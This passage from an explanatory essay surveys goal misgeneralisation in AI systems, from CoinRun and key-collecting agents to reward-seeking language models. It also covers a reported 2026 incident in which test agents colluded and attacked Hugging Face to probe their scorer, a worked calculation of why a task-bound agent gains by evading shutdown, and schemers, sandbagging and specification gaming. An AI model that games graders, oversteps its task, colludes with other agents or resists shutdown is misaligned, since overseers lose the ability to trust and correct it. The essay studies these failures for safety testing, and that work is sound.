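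To make this precise, the researchers compared two explanations of a path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

The term p_agt averages over possible goals R, weighted by how plausible each is beforehand, and p_dev averages over fixed rules d, which prescribe moves without reference to a goal. A policy counts as pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for the policy that walked to the old square and about 7% for the one that got stuck. The calculation is feasible only in tiny environments, because realistic ones allow too many possible goals.

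KataGo's losses to ring attacks show incompetence in a much stronger system, which still played to win but misjudged the position. Langosco and colleagues consider such failures less dangerous than competent pursuit of the wrong goal, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. That generally seems right, though an accident can be serious if the system controls something important.

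### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call the competent failure goal misgeneralisation. Their best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

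An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it quite often by accident, which can look like partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Slightly more varied training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. Both remedies require somebody to notice that the coin's position matters. This is easy in CoinRun, but the equivalent feature in a language model's training is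 much harder to spot.

It was also unclear which wrong goal the agent had learned, so the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there, so its goal was apparently to move right, not to reach the wall. But the critic, the part of this small system that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the same reward. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

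None of this requires search. "Move right and avoid obstacles" could be a set of learned heuristics, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. So a model that never compares alternatives can still appear, from its behaviour, to pursue the wrong goal competently.

In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) counts the keys such agents carry to check that they are not merely incompetent. In levels with at most three reachable chests, an agent holding more than three keys is clearly still good at collecting them.

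In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that many of these examples depend on very simple systems. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. He expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and train on more kinds of situation, as it does in people.

An early language-model case involved DeepMind's Gopher. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), it asked redundant questions before evaluating expressions that had no unknown values, because it had learned to ask at least one question. The mistake is harmless, and a stronger model might well not make it.

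The more recent *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a direct instruction conflicts with hints about what will earn reward. As reinforcement learning for capabilities continued, the model increasingly favoured the hints. In ordinary training, following the instruction usually earns the reward, just as running right usually led to the coin, so only an unusual test can distinguish a model that follows instructions from one that pursues reward. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

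The parallel with CoinRun is inexact. The CoinRun agent earned little reward in the new levels, whereas a reward-seeking model may earn a lot and fail only by the standard its developers had in mind. But the case does answer part of Thorstad's objection, because the model can understand the instruction well and still act on something else.

Reward-seeking can also extend far beyond the behaviour that training rewarded. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have 52 biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, although their only link to the trained ones was its knowledge that reward models favour them. The researchers built this model deliberately, so the result shows that such an objective can spread across unrelated tasks, but not how often ordinary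 training produces one.

### A task goal pursued too hard

Even an appropriate goal limited to a single answer can cause harm if the model gives weight to nothing else. Suppose a model's answer to a problem has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each check halves the remaining chance of error. The first check raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, the sixth by about 0.16 and the seventh by about 0.08. If the model also gives weight to the computation it uses, and a check must add at least 0.1 points to justify that computation, it will stop after six. If its only goal is a correct answer, another check is always worthwhile, however much computing power it takes from other users.

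A related problem is that the stated measure of success may differ from what people want. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which do not involve coding, where they could score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model exploited the measure at non-negligible rates in most of the settings, with Grok 4 doing so most often and Claude models least often.

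The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those whose tasks, by mistake, had no solution.

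A local objective seems to have been enough to cause harm on this scale. Understanding the scorer was useful for passing this evaluation, and METR's account of the motive requires no aim beyond passing. The agents also hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions, since METR describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

But the goal of passing their own tasks does not explain everything the agents did. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that agents often helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks, and that some risked failing their tasks so that the group could learn something. They may have shared the goal of beating the scorer, or they may have learned to cooperate with whoever asked. Either would extend beyond a single agent's task but could still be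 confined to the evaluation.

The agents may also have had a more general tendency to pursue high scores. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, appears to cheat because cheating raises its score. Such a tendency would operate in every evaluation, though it might aim only at the score of the current one. The evidence about motive is also limited, because METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data did not include all of the activity.

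### Good behaviour that stops when the context changes

After safety training, an Anthropic model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, which is a clear example of failure through a change of context. One explanation is that its good behaviour was a habit tied to chats. But a reward-seeking model that always aims to please whoever is grading it could show the same pattern if it believes that different graders want different things.

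If researchers changed only what they tell a model about its grader, as in a test for approval-seeking, a habit tied to chats should hardly change, while a reward-seeking model should adapt its behaviour to the new description. *Demand characteristics* argues that a model can adapt in this way without having a misaligned goal. Models learn about evaluations from their training text, and reinforcement learning can strengthen their reasoning about what a test is meant to detect, because that reasoning happens to earn reward.

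### Whether goals that end with the task make a system safe

Many arguments about dangerous AI concern instrumental behaviour, meaning actions such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any goal. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* frames the worry around AIs with long-term goals, and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) includes long-term motivations among the conditions for that worry. If dangerous instrumental behaviour needs a long-lived goal, and local goals end with the task, then local objectives should make a system safe. DragonGod's *Contra "Strong Coherence"* concludes more cautiously that instrumental behaviour in systems without one fixed goal might look very different from what people expected.

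The premise about long-lived goals is too strong, because resources and evasion can also help within a single task. Suppose an agent earns reward only if it finishes its task, and each hour there is a 1% chance that somebody shuts it down. It can prevent shutdown, but doing so would make it fail 5% of the time. Its chance of finishing a task of T hours is 0.99^T if it accepts the risk of shutdown and 0.95 if it doesn't. Accepting the risk is better for a one-hour task, but evasion is better for tasks of six hours or more. In a 100-hour task, evasion raises the chance of success from 37% to 95%. The calculation doesn't depend on what the task is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly treats human override as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and adds that even ordinary goals can create this incentive.

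Thorstad would reply that an agent need not take every action that would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a good reply for agents whose other values are active when they act. A local optimiser may lack that restraint. The model that minimises miles on a route request ignores the toll, even though it takes money into account on a shopping request. An agent that values honesty when it talks to users might likewise give it no weight while trying to pass a test. Learned habits, such as refusing certain actions, could hold the agent back, but only in situations to which those habits extend.

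*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that mathematical results about instrumental behaviour are more likely to predict what agents do when they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Few tasks offer that chance, and the more ordinary danger is that, during a task, an agent takes access, data or computing power that it should have left alone.

The assumption that local goals end with the task is less reassuring when tasks are long. In Carlsmith's analysis, a model whose only goal is reward within an episode has no reason to support a takeover that would benefit it only later, but this protection weakens if developers train it on very long episodes. Short episodes don't guarantee short-lived goals either. In an example from Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes learns to collect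 as many as possible over all time. Even a goal about a single task can last indefinitely. A model whose goal is that the recorded score for its task never be changed has a reason to guard that record long after the task is over.

Memory and cooperation can also link short tasks into longer projects. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can cover many separate conversations. It argues that an agent seeking reward on the episode could choose to disempower people only if the episode contains enough actions to do so or if agents collude across episodes. Cotra reports that the agents' joint projects in July outlasted individual agents. An agent can read what its predecessors left, take on the next step as its own task, and leave notes for its successors. The project then continues for days even though no agent has a goal that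 lasts that long.

### Risks that weaken without a long-lived goal

Some of the most feared behaviour depends on outcomes after the task ends. A schemer, in Carlsmith's terminology, is a model that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. It gives something up or takes a risk now for an outcome that may be years away. A model whose goals end with the episode has no reason to do this. If its episode lasts a week and a takeover could not succeed for six months, it would gain nothing by preparing for one. It might even report another AI that was preparing a takeover, if reporting earned a reward.

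The same reasoning applies to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A schemer might hide a dangerous skill so that developers underestimate it. A model that cares only about reward on the episode would lose by doing this when success is easy to check and earns full reward. For example, developers might ask it to make a blue banana appear on the screen of a protected computer. Such a model also has no reason to plant weaknesses in its developers' software for later use.

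A partial or local optimiser has little reason to protect its goal from further training. DragonGod notes that deceptive alignment, in which a model feigns good behaviour to keep its objective, seems to require a mesa-optimiser coherent enough to resist changes to that objective. Carlsmith expects a model with a misguided goal limited to the episode to pursue that goal openly when it gets the chance, even if developers will then train the goal away.

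Developers can run what Carlsmith calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model a reward for bad behaviour and see whether it accepts. A schemer may decline so that it isn't caught, but a model that wants reward on the episode should accept if it believes the offer. Redwood Research also expects such a model to monitor its own copies fairly reliably, since it gains nothing by covering for them, as long as people can recognise the misbehaviour it reports.

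The July agents partly fit this picture. Cotra writes that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, which is one reason investigators could learn so much about them. She also thinks they could easily have done more to fool people if they had not been concentrating on the automated scorer. Redwood Research's later piece, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, describes models that aim to perform well in training and evaluations as notably safer than schemers but still a substantial concern. A model without a lasting goal is less likely to engage in long-term deception, but no less likely to cheat or break rules during a task.

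### What follows for testing

Finding no problems with a model in one context is weak evidence about how it will behave in another, where it may act on a different habit or goal. Checking each step of a long task does not solve this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions, and that evidence that a method catches errors in individual steps does not show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective.

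A partial optimiser may search rarely in tests and much more often in use, so tests can understate how often it will do harm. Suppose a model does harm only when it searches for a way to complete its task, and only one search in 50 leads to harm. If it searches on 1% of the test tasks, it does harm on 0.02% of them, and there is an 82% chance that 1,000 tests will show no harm. If people then give it harder tasks and it searches on half of them, it will do harm on about ten in every 1,000, even though the model has not changed and was not hiding anything in the tests.

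Tests should therefore include tasks on which the model's habits fail, such as problems that have no solution. In July, OpenAI's agents faced impossible tasks by accident. Developers could set such tasks deliberately, in a properly isolated system, and vary whether agents can cooperate and how long they have. Developers should also separate factors that usually go together, such as the instruction and the reward. They should record what the model achieves as well as whether it fails, because a low score alone could mean either that the model was confused or that it was doing something else very well.

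If a test reveals reward-seeking and developers train the model until it passes, the model may have learned only to recognise that test and behave well on it. Redwood Research warns that removing easily noticed misaligned models can leave developers with ones that are harder to detect, including schemers. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training, but when those tests keep finding problems, competition gives developers a reason to train against them anyway.
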